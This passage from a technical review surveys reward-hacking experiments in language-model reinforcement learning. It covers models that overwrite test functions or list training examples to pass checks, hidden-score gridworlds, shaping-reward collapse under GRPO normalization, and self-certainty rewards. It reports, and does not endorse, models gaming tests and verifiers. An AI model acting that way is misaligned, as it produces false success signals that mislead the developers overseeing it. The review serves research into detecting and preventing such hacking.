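One proposed remedy is to audit some of the passing answers for real correctness and use the hacks found to estimate which parameter change would make hacks more probable. The method removes the part of that change that would alter the pass rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains. This correction doesn't affect how fast the pass rate grows, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The total probability of hacks falls only if the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward.

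In the digit task, the correction raised accuracy to 97.2% with audits of every passing answer and to 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them. The quarter-audit result matters more, because a developer who can audit everything could use the audit as the reward. But that result may overstate how well the method works, since every prompt in this task invited the same kind of hack and a few audited examples could represent the rest. The formal guarantee requires the audits to cover all hacks the policy produces, although partial coverage can work if the correction still points in the right direction.

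### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A check can be fooled without any tampering. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The check ran the rule on the same trains and compared its output with the true labels.

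An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name also passes the check. GPT-5 mini wrote such a list, while GPT-5 wrote a disguised version, a rule whose conditions named particular cars.

To find these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and left properties such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names does not. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. They ran 1,000 tasks, of which 250 were in the hardest tier:

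| Model | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts on hard tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training on verifiable rewards, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models that they class as trained without such rewards took none. This comparison is weak because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 took no shortcuts despite this training. The 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 make a better comparison, since OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and began to take shortcuts.

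Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the check. With the original check, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the check used renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero.

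That repair was possible because the rule does not depend on names. It does not carry over directly to tasks where renaming cannot distinguish a real solution from a shortcut.

### Lenient checks and noisy checks

Arunkumar and colleagues varied the check more widely, in a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. Their model explained why access rules allowed or blocked an action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The true score is mainly the F1 score of the features the model cites, so citing irrelevant features lowers it.

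A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps against imperfect checks, and its true score was recorded during training. Where two numbers appear, they come from two runs.

| Reward during training | Measured reward at the end | True score (0.731 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
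| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random error per feature | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score with one access rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

The checks in the second and third rows don't penalize irrelevant features. Under the check for sufficient features, the model went from citing five or six features to about eight, much as the chemistry agent rewarded for recall learned to make extra calls.

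Random error in the check lowered the true score about as much as leniency did. The noisy check gave scores below the true ones, which would at least prompt a developer to investigate, while the lenient checks gave near-perfect scores to a model that had become worse.

Rewarding only the decision caused little hacking because the model soon had little to learn from. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so attempts earned identical rewards in 137 of the 150 steps. A missing access rule made the check's scores much too low, but this did no harm because the check still ranked most explanations correctly.

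Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check scored the worse of two answers higher, and weighted this by the share of training steps that had a learning signal. For the same weighted error, checks that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as checks that scored too harshly. A lenient check can teach the model a particular bad habit, while a harsh one mostly fails to reward good attempts.

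The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second software implementation, the check for sufficient features again left the model worse than training on the exact score did in all ten comparisons, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

### A coding environment with a deliberate loophole

In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming exercises from LeetCode and left a loophole in the scoring that let a solution replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named that function but did not explain the loophole. Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers.

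Without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps in every run. After 200 steps, about 79% of answers to held-out problems passed only the model's own version of the tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. The true success rate with the loophole available was therefore between 14% and 21%, compared with about 12% before training.

The researchers compared several countermeasures with a clean baseline, a model trained on the same problems without the loophole. One countermeasure subtracted a penalty from the reward when a detector flagged a hack, and another left flagged attempts out of the update. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking near zero and exclusion kept it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method solved more held-out problems than the clean baseline, but the researchers could not establish why. These results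 show that a model can learn the task despite the loophole, although a developer with a perfect detector would have little need for the flawed check.

Imperfect detectors gave mixed results, and the rewards explain one of the failures. A properly formatted answer earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3.0. The penalty was also 3.0. If the detector is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

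0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking still earned a higher average reward than an honest wrong answer, which earned 0.5, and it spread in one of three runs. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.10, but it would also penalize honest answers more heavily when the detector flagged them by mistake.

Accuracy alone did not determine which detectors worked. A detector that read the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet penalizing the attempts it flagged prevented hacking in all three runs. A language-model judge was right about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalizing the attempts it flagged still gave some protection, but when the researchers excluded those attempts from the training batch instead, hacking took over in two of three runs. Exclusion shrinks the batch, so the few hacks that remain can dominate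 the update. The researchers also told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, then removed that instruction. This gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can leave undetected ones in place. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt. Flagged attempts update only a small added set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. On arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, this brought hacking close to zero and raised the solve rate on a version of the puzzles without loopholes by about 16 percentage points. The method also needed a second, hack-free set of tasks to train the remaining parameters.

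### Visible and hidden rewards in small gridworlds

Sometimes the reward leaves out part of what the developer wants, and no single result contains an error. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid puzzles into text. The agent receives a visible reward in each puzzle, and some puzzles also have a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

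In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal by crossing a particular tile. The visible reward penalizes the crossing only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalizes it. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it can collect the visible reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. The untrained models scored near the bottom on both measures and showed no comparable gap, so training on the visible reward created it:

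| Puzzle and model size | Visible reward after training | Hidden score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0, with about 50 possible |

The models found a rewarded behavior so early that they never tried the intended route. In Absent Supervisor, finer credit for individual steps did not help, nor did a prompt encouraging exploration or a longer record of past moves. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

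It is debatable how much of this is hacking, since the prompts never told the models the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. They did not report the same test with the trained models, so some of the gap may exist because those models had no way to know the goal. Budget limits also ended the 14-billion-parameter runs on these two puzzles before they fully converged.

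### Whether these cases are collapses

Measured reward rose in all of these runs, but true performance did not follow a single pattern.

| Case | True performance |
|---|---|
| Digit replacement | Fell to 2.2% correct, from roughly 30% |
| Arithmetic puzzles, no countermeasure | Fell far below the starting model in two of three runs |
| Access-rule explanations, lenient checks | Fell from 0.731 to between 0.639 and 0.692 |
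| Health questions, judge with a bonus for self-praise | Fell from 42.8 to 36.1 |
| Train rules, original check | Stalled from about step 250 |
| Coding with a loophole | Ended slightly higher, with a late decline in some runs |
| Gridworlds | Rose in Absent Supervisor; stuck near zero in Boat Race |

The digit task and the arithmetic puzzles both meet the definition of collapse. The starting figure for the digit task is approximate because it comes from the mix of fine-tuning examples. That mix also made hacks unusually common at the start, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it would in ordinary training. The arithmetic puzzles are closer to ordinary training in their starting hack rate, since the model hacked in only 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning began.

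The other cases differ largely in which answers the hacks replaced. GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of the hardest train tasks, so its 184 shortcuts mostly replaced answers that would have failed anyway. The coding model had also solved few of its problems before training. In the digit task, hacks and correct answers started out about equally common, so hacks could reach 97% of all answers only by replacing the correct ones. Late in some of the coding runs, after the model had learned to replace the tests in almost every attempt, it also stopped giving correct answers that it had given earlier.

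## How group normalization magnifies a small shaping reward

In the cases so far, agents exploited something that was rewarded, such as calling a review tool or giving an answer that merely passed the tests. A shaping reward can also ruin an agent when it is much smaller than the reward for success, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group before using them. Wang traced this failure in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where shaping could change the total reward for an attempt by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for a success. The agents still ended up completing almost no tasks. The title refers to a puzzle about theories in which minds try to minimize surprise, since such a mind ought to stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

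### A reward for predicting the next observation

Wang's prediction reward was 0.1 times the change in the agent's prediction score. It covered three features of the next observation: the agent's location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of any container there. Researchers use such rewards in the hope that an agent that can foresee the results of its actions will need fewer successes to learn from.

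Wang used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic world of rooms and devices with hidden rules. Three of the 74 runs had not finished when Wang published the results. Most runs lasted 150 training steps, each with 8 tasks and 4 attempts per task. Every five steps, Wang tested the agent on up to 32 games, then averaged the last six tests to get a final score. Wang also tested many of the finished agents on 140 games. This larger test matters because a single 32-game test can be off by almost nine percentage points by chance.

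Wang also wrote predictions for the runs in advance and published a cryptographic digest of each, so readers can verify that the wording did not change afterwards. Several of these predictions were wrong.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose that every attempt in a group fails. Each attempt gets the same task reward C, plus a shaping total of λsᵢ, where sᵢ is the sum of its score changes and λ is the coefficient (0.1 in most of Wang's runs). The group's mean is C + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσₛ, where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums. The advantage is then

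Aᵢ = (C + λsᵢ − C − λs̄) / (λσₛ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The coefficient λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The constant ε would start to matter only if λ were as small as a few millionths.

If four failed attempts have sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and λ is 0.1, their shaping rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. If λ is 0.01, the rewards and their standard deviation are ten times smaller. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 in both cases. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.) A lone success among four attempts has an advantage of +1.73, so a small difference in prediction pushes the policy almost as hard as completing the task.

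A single success in the group changes this. If the fourth attempt succeeds, it earns 10.08 and the standard deviation rises to about 4.35. Two failures whose rewards differ by 0.02 now differ by less than 0.005 in advantage, compared with 0.89 in the all-fail group. Making the coefficient λ ten times smaller now also makes that difference about ten times smaller. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same results for a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The coefficient of an extra reward cancels when all the answers agree, but generally does not when they disagree.

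The shaping reward therefore has very little influence on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and full influence on tasks that it never solves. This can be useful, because it lets partial credit for unit tests produce a training signal from four failed attempts. *Tev* (2026) relies on this effect to train agents on long tasks with a reward for progress. In one set of 24 groups, all 192 attempts failed the final check, but the progress score still gave every group a signal. *Tev* accepts that λ cancels in such groups and argues that this is safe only because its score measures exact progress towards the finished task. Wang's agents, by contrast, could raise their prediction score without making any such progress.

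### Why the measured advantages were larger still

In groups where all four attempts failed, Wang measured advantages of ±5 to ±9. The values can be this large because the software treats every step as a separate sample, computing the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, which can number up to 200. The largest possible advantage among n samples in this software is (n−1)/√n, which is about 14 for 200 steps but would be only 1.5 if each of the four attempts were one sample.

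Suppose that the prediction score stays the same on 196 of 200 steps, rises by 0.5 on two and falls by 0.5 on two. With λ at 0.1, the reward is +0.05 for each rise, −0.05 for each fall and zero for the other steps. The standard deviation over the pool is about 0.007, so the rises get advantages of about +7 and the falls about −7. The rises and falls can cancel within each attempt, leaving a shaping total of zero. The limit of 0.1 on that total therefore doesn't prevent large advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the single-step rewards.

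Wang tested the cancellation by training with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three agents collapsed. This fits the derivation but does not prove that the prediction reward was responsible, because the agent also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. Four invalid actions in a pool of 200 would each get an advantage of −7 even without shaping. With λ at 0.01, the 0.1 penalty is ten times the largest shaping reward a single step can earn, so the prediction reward would dominate only in groups with very few invalid actions.

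Wang concedes that the three runs cannot separate the two effects. Better evidence comes from the ordinary agents, which had the same penalty, the same normalization and as many all-fail groups early in training. None of them collapsed.

### From early gains to a fixed loop

An action that takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar tends to lower its prediction score, so training makes such actions less likely. The agent then explores less and succeeds less often. As a result, every attempt fails in more of the groups, which gives the prediction reward more influence. In two runs with logs of the share of all-fail groups, that share climbed to 100% at about the time success reached zero, and stayed there. Wang estimates that it fell to about a quarter in healthy runs.

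The collapsed agents predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. Once every prediction is right, the score stops changing and the prediction reward is also zero, so the agent gets no reward that would lead it to change its behavior. Wang's attempts to revive collapsed agents all failed.

In a replay, Wang ran a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one of the same size for 12 games each. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for the healthy agent. But only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a developer who monitored formatting and valid actions would have judged the collapsed agent better.

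The three model sizes reached this state at different times:

| Model size | Early peak | Decline begins | First check at zero | Ordinary agent, last six checks | Ordinary agent, 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | none | step 15–20 | step 30 | 20.9% | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | about step 45 | step 85 | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | about step 48 | step 65 | 32.8% | 45.0% |

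The smallest model scored 18.8% once, at step 15, which is within the noise. The two larger models improved faster than the ordinary agents at first, but neither peak was clearly higher than the score an ordinary agent eventually reached. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 40.6%, compared with 32.8% for the ordinary agent, but that agent scored 45.0% on the larger test.

Wang had predicted that larger models would last longer. After the 8-billion-parameter agent collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter one, Wang proposed that the timing depends on whether the agent learns to predict faster than it learns the task. There is little evidence that model size affects the timing in either direction. A second 4-billion-parameter run that differed only in its random seed reached zero at step 55, before the 8-billion-parameter run did. Runs with groups of 8 and 16 attempts, and correspondingly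 fewer tasks, reached zero at steps 135 and 80.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The derivation implies that collapse requires a shaping reward, groups in which every attempt fails, and division by the group's spread. Wang removed each of these in turn, using the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Training setup | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, standard GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
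| Prediction reward, standard GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean-only normalization | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, mean-only normalization | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Unpredictable noise instead of the prediction score | 23.4% | |

Mean-only normalization gives the clearest result because it changes a single setting and takes the agent from almost no successes to the level of ordinary training. With the division removed, the agent also did about as well without the prediction reward as with it.

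Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, although it removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each training step. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the score on the checks was ten points below ordinary training's. On the larger test the gap was only about two points, so it is unclear whether dropping the groups hurt performance.

Separate normalization comes from *GDPO* (2026), which normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In Wang's version, the prediction reward could contribute at most 0.1 to the advantage, and its measured contribution was 0.066 to 0.077. Under mean-only normalization it contributed more, up to 0.098, but did no harm, so the size of the contribution doesn't explain the harm under separate normalization. Wang attributes it to separate normalization scaling even tiny differences in the reward to the same fixed size,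 while a mean-only contribution shrinks as the differences do. A second run with separate normalization scored 42.2% on the checks, slightly above its matched ordinary agent, but 32.1% on the larger test, almost nine points below that agent.

The noise run replaced the prediction score with random values that varied as much from step to step but the agent could not influence. Success fell by half, but the agent did not collapse in 150 training steps. Magnified variation can evidently harm learning even when the agent has nothing to exploit. Success seems to fall to zero only when the agent can control the signal.

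Other training methods test the role of the division more directly:

| Method | How it scales the advantage | With prediction reward | Same method without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Divides by the spread within groups | 0.0% | |
| PPO | Uses a learned estimate of how well the agent should do | 37.5% | |
| RLOO | Subtracts the mean of the other attempts, with no division | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | Divides by the spread across the whole batch | 48.4% | 55.2% |

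Only the method that divides by the standard deviation within each group collapsed. REINFORCE++ is an especially informative comparison because it also divides by a standard deviation, but one computed over the whole batch. It probably avoided collapse because a batch usually contains some successes, which keep the standard deviation large compared with the shaping rewards. Each score comes from one run and from the small checks, so the gaps between the methods that did not collapse mean little.

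### The same reward in WebShop and HiddenRule-Gym

Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model in two versions of WebShop, counting only perfect purchases as successes. In the full store, which has 1.18 million products, an ordinary agent ended at 29.2%. The agent with the prediction reward performed about as well for the first 60 or so training steps, then declined, and its success rate stayed at zero from about step 105. In a smaller store with 1,000 products, the ordinary agent reached 60.4%, but the agent with the prediction reward never rose above 9.4% and ended at 1.0%. Mean-only normalization raised that agent's success rate to 59.4%.

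These results extend the finding beyond ALFWorld, but the derivation does not fully explain them. WebShop gives partial credit for imperfect purchases, so failed attempts usually earn different task rewards and strict all-fail groups do not form. Wang suggests that differences in prediction still outweighed differences in task score, from the first step in the small store and later in the full one. The runs did not record the measurement that would confirm this.

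HiddenRule-Gym was too difficult for a collapse to show. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter agent solved 10.7% of the games, barely more than the 7.7% that random valid actions achieve. This was also the only environment where a prediction reward accompanied a clear improvement. Wang could calculate how much of the information about the environment's state each prediction target covered. Success reached 34.3% with mean-only normalization and a target that covered about half of that information. Part of this gain may come from the normalization, since the ordinary agent used standard GRPO. A target that covered 90% gave no improvement, perhaps because it was too hard for a small model to predict.

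### A criterion based on variance

Wang generalizes from this finding that, under standard-deviation normalization, a dense reward is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups and this variation dominates the advantages. By this standard, a tiny reward that keeps fluctuating would be more dangerous than a large one that soon becomes constant.

The first version of the study made a stronger claim. In its abstract, Wang called signals "structurally amplifier-safe" if their variance disappears by the time the agent masters them. Three other rewards on ALFWorld tested the idea:

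| What the reward paid for | What happened to the signal | 140 games (ordinary agents average 44.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | Became constant almost at once | 38.6% |
| Improvement in prediction accuracy | Accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and kept fluctuating | 32.1% |
| Correct answers to recall questions | Recall rose slowly from 0.65 to 0.95 | 44.3% |

The reward for improvement should have faded as the agent approached perfect prediction, so it was safe according to the original claim. But the agent never reached perfect prediction, the reward did not fade, and the run ended with much worse results than ordinary training. Wang then revised the criterion to track the variance throughout training instead of only at the end.

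The revised criterion wrongly predicts harm from the recall reward, whose variance persisted. The agent did as well by the end as with ordinary training. The noise run led Wang to add the condition that the agent must be able to control the signal. The recall and improvement rewards meet both conditions, but neither caused a collapse. Wang suggests that collapse may also require a useless behaviour that maximizes the signal without penalty, such as a perfectly predictable loop, but did not test this.

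The criterion is most useful for flagging rewards that might cause collapse. It fits the collapses that a reward caused, but it doesn't predict which of the flagged rewards will cause one. Developers could easily monitor it by logging how much of the variation within each group comes from shaping, since the trainer receives the shaping and task rewards separately. Wang's runs recorded only batch averages.

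### How much the study can support

Chance is unlikely to explain the main contrast. Outside HiddenRule-Gym, Wang counts eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the standard normalization throughout, and all eleven collapsed. Mean-only normalization rescued only one run on ALFWorld and one on WebShop, but it improved each by more than 50 percentage points. Smaller differences are much less certain. Three ordinary 4-billion-parameter agents that differed only in their random seed ended between 39.1% and 51.6% on the checks, a range wide enough to account for most of the gaps between the surviving runs.

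Wang, an independent researcher and the study's only author, released the code and reported the failed predictions along with the successful ones. All the comparisons use Qwen3 models and one software framework, and nearly all the collapses come from one kind of prediction reward. Wang notes that another system, RWML, trained successfully on ALFWorld with a reward for predictions, although that reward was based on how close a prediction was instead of how much the score had changed.

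The training budget may matter more. Wang used 32 attempts per training step, a quarter of the usual number, to fit all the runs into the available computing. Published GRPO agents trained with the full budget reach roughly 73% to 83% on ALFWorld, far above Wang's ordinary agents. Less successful agents have more groups in which every attempt fails, and these groups give the shaping reward its influence. With the full budget, the collapse might therefore take longer or not happen at all. Wang's only full-budget run had no prediction reward, so it doesn't test this.

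### A length penalty with the same effect

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026), an independent follow-up, supports the role of the division in a different setting. Yu trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with five answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1, and every answer lost up to λ depending on its length, so when all five answers were wrong, the shortest scored highest. Yu based the design on an incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to 7 under a shaped reward.

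Yu also compared two ways of removing groups that provide no signal. One dropped groups whose total rewards were all equal, and the other dropped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. The table shows accuracy after 40 training steps with λ at 0.3. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MATH consists of harder ones.

| Problems and model size | Groups dropped | Standard GRPO | Mean-only normalization |
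|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | All right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| MATH, 7 billion | None | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| MATH, 7 billion | Equal total rewards | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| MATH, 7 billion | All right or all wrong | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The GSM8K model had started at about 71.5%. In the collapsed runs, its answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Dropping groups with equal total rewards did not help, because wrong answers of different lengths have different totals, so groups with only wrong answers stayed in.

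This mistake is easy to make. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and draws replacements. Its standard recipe checks whether a group is uniform by comparing right and wrong answers, but the software also lets a developer compare total rewards. With the length penalty in place, changing this setting lowered Yu's final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0% without any error message. A developer could have noticed the problem in the trainer's log, which recorded extra attempts to refill the batch in 29 of 40 steps with the right setting and in none with the wrong one.

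In Yu's calculation for a typical all-fail group, the shaped rewards ranged from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The advantages were about ±1.4 with division by the standard deviation and ±0.12 without it. Without the division, a group with both right and wrong answers has advantages of about ±0.7, so real successes carry roughly six times as much weight as the shaping differences in an all-fail group.

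These experiments also show that a collapse does not require the very large advantages in Wang's runs. Yu's software compared whole answers in groups of five, which limits advantages to about 1.8. The size of the advantages was not enough to cause a collapse either. The model did not collapse when Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, or when wrong answers earned more for proper formatting. Yu suggests that shortening is dangerous because it removes the answer, while padding and formatting leave it in place. This is close to Wang's idea that a collapse requires a useless behaviour that loses no reward.

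The danger also depended on how hard the problems were for the model. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 91.3% of the GSM8K problems before training, and at most one group in 32 had no correct answers, so the length penalty had few chances to affect training. Partial credit is most tempting when a task is hard for the model, which is also when all-fail groups are most common.

Yu ran the main GSM8K comparison four times under standard GRPO and most other settings once. Each run lasted 40 steps. Yu knew of Wang's study and set out to examine the filter setting, so Yu's study is an independent test of the mechanism rather than a repeat of the prediction experiment. Both studies used Qwen models, so the result still needs to be tested on another model family.

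### What the division is good for

When success is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes less difference than these cases suggest. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that the standard deviation of a mixed group of up to 16 pass-or-fail attempts is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about two. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compared the two forms of normalization under a pass-or-fail reward and found no clear difference in how well the model answered.

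Rare successes do count for less without the division, and a short calculation shows by how much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the standard deviation of a group with k successes among G attempts as

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

If the typical difference between successful and failed attempts is held fixed, the update is proportional to σ under standard GRPO, which divides by σ, and to σ² under mean-only normalization. For one success in 32 attempts, σ is 0.17, and for 16 successes it is 0.5. The half-solved task therefore has about 2.9 times the influence of the nearly unsolved one under standard GRPO, and 8.3 times under mean-only normalization. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by σ as a way to adjust the step size automatically, with larger steps for tasks whose rewards vary little.

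This defence holds only if the remaining variation in reward reflects how well the attempts went. If the variation is mostly noise, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. In a group of 16 where one attempt scores higher and the other 15 tie, the higher one gets an advantage of +3.75, whether it leads by a full point or by 0.1 of partial credit that might be a grading error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a task's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses mean-only normalization for its agents to avoid magnifying noise.

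The division also hurt forecasting. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to assign probabilities to future events, using rewards designed so that honest probabilities score best. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and their scores steadily worsened, although its most likely answer was right about as often. In the simulated control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the division made almost no difference in most tests, but it lowered performance in one short-horizon task, where starting positions with almost identical results counted as much as more informative ones.

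The strongest evidence for the division comes from *GDPO*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs each, standard GRPO and mean-only normalization reached similar accuracy, at 30.2% and 29.3%. But the model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time, while the one trained with mean-only normalization never did. A plausible reason is that, without rescaling, differences in the reward for correct calls outweighed the formatting reward. Mean-only normalization keeps a small reward small, even when the developer needs the model to learn the behaviour it rewards.

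## Rewards computed from the model's own confidence

The rewards described so far depend on something outside the agent, such as a unit test, a grader or the environment's next reply. Good tests take a lot of work to write, and many tasks have no answer key. Some developers therefore reward a model for its own confidence, assuming it tends to be more confident in its correct answers. This assumption often holds early in training but fails later, because training also raises the model's confidence in wrong answers.

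### How confidence rises without better answers

One such reward is negative token entropy. At each position t in a response of T tokens, the model has a probability distribution pₜ over the next token. The reward is the average entropy of these distributions, with a minus sign:

r = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

When the reward is the negative of the average token entropy, its maximum is zero, which the model reaches if it is certain of every token. A 200-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.5. If the model adds 1,800 tokens of a repeated phrase with an average entropy of 0.01, the reward rises to about −0.06, although the solution is the same. The model can also raise the reward by leaving out steps it is unsure of, even if the solution needs them.

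Majority vote rewards agreement instead. The model answers the same problem N times, and a program extracts the final answers a₁ to a_N:

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose five of eight responses give 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. Under GRPO, each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29, so the correct answer becomes less likely. Once all eight responses give 12, the reward is at its maximum and the group no longer provides a training signal.

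### Four certainty rewards on programming problems

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four certainty rewards with ordinary GRPO, which scored programs on real tests. They left out majority vote because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes agreement hard to define. Besides token entropy, they used three other measures:

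- Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution.
- Trajectory entropy, despite its name, rewards the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose.
- Probability disparity is the average gap between the two most likely tokens.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. It was trained on 6,753 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt, and no KL penalty. It was evaluated on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems.

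| Reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | | 15.4% (step 100) |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (about step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |

Token entropy's early lead over real tests is about three of the 279 problems, and it compares one run's best checkpoint with the other's result at step 100. The lead also disappeared when the models were allowed 16,000 tokens per response. Under that limit, at step 80, the model trained on real tests solved 17.9%, compared with 14.0% for token entropy and 14.7% for trajectory entropy.

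Jin and colleagues describe all four certainty runs as collapses because the responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Responses from the model trained on real tests still averaged about 5,300. The certainty-trained models also used less than half as many words associated with reasoning, and repeated themselves more. In task success, the self-certainty run looks most like a collapse, with accuracy falling almost two-fifths from its peak. The other three seem to have been held back rather than to have collapsed.

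The appendix of Jin and colleagues describes three of these runs differently. With 16 attempts per problem, responses from every model except the self-certainty one grew to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, while their entropy fell almost to zero. The paper does not reconcile the two accounts. Both outcomes are possible under these rewards because a model can raise its average certainty either by cutting uncertain steps or by padding the response with predictable text.

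Confidence also became less useful as a guide to correctness. At step 105, the model trained on self-certainty was more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more than they did after training on real tests.

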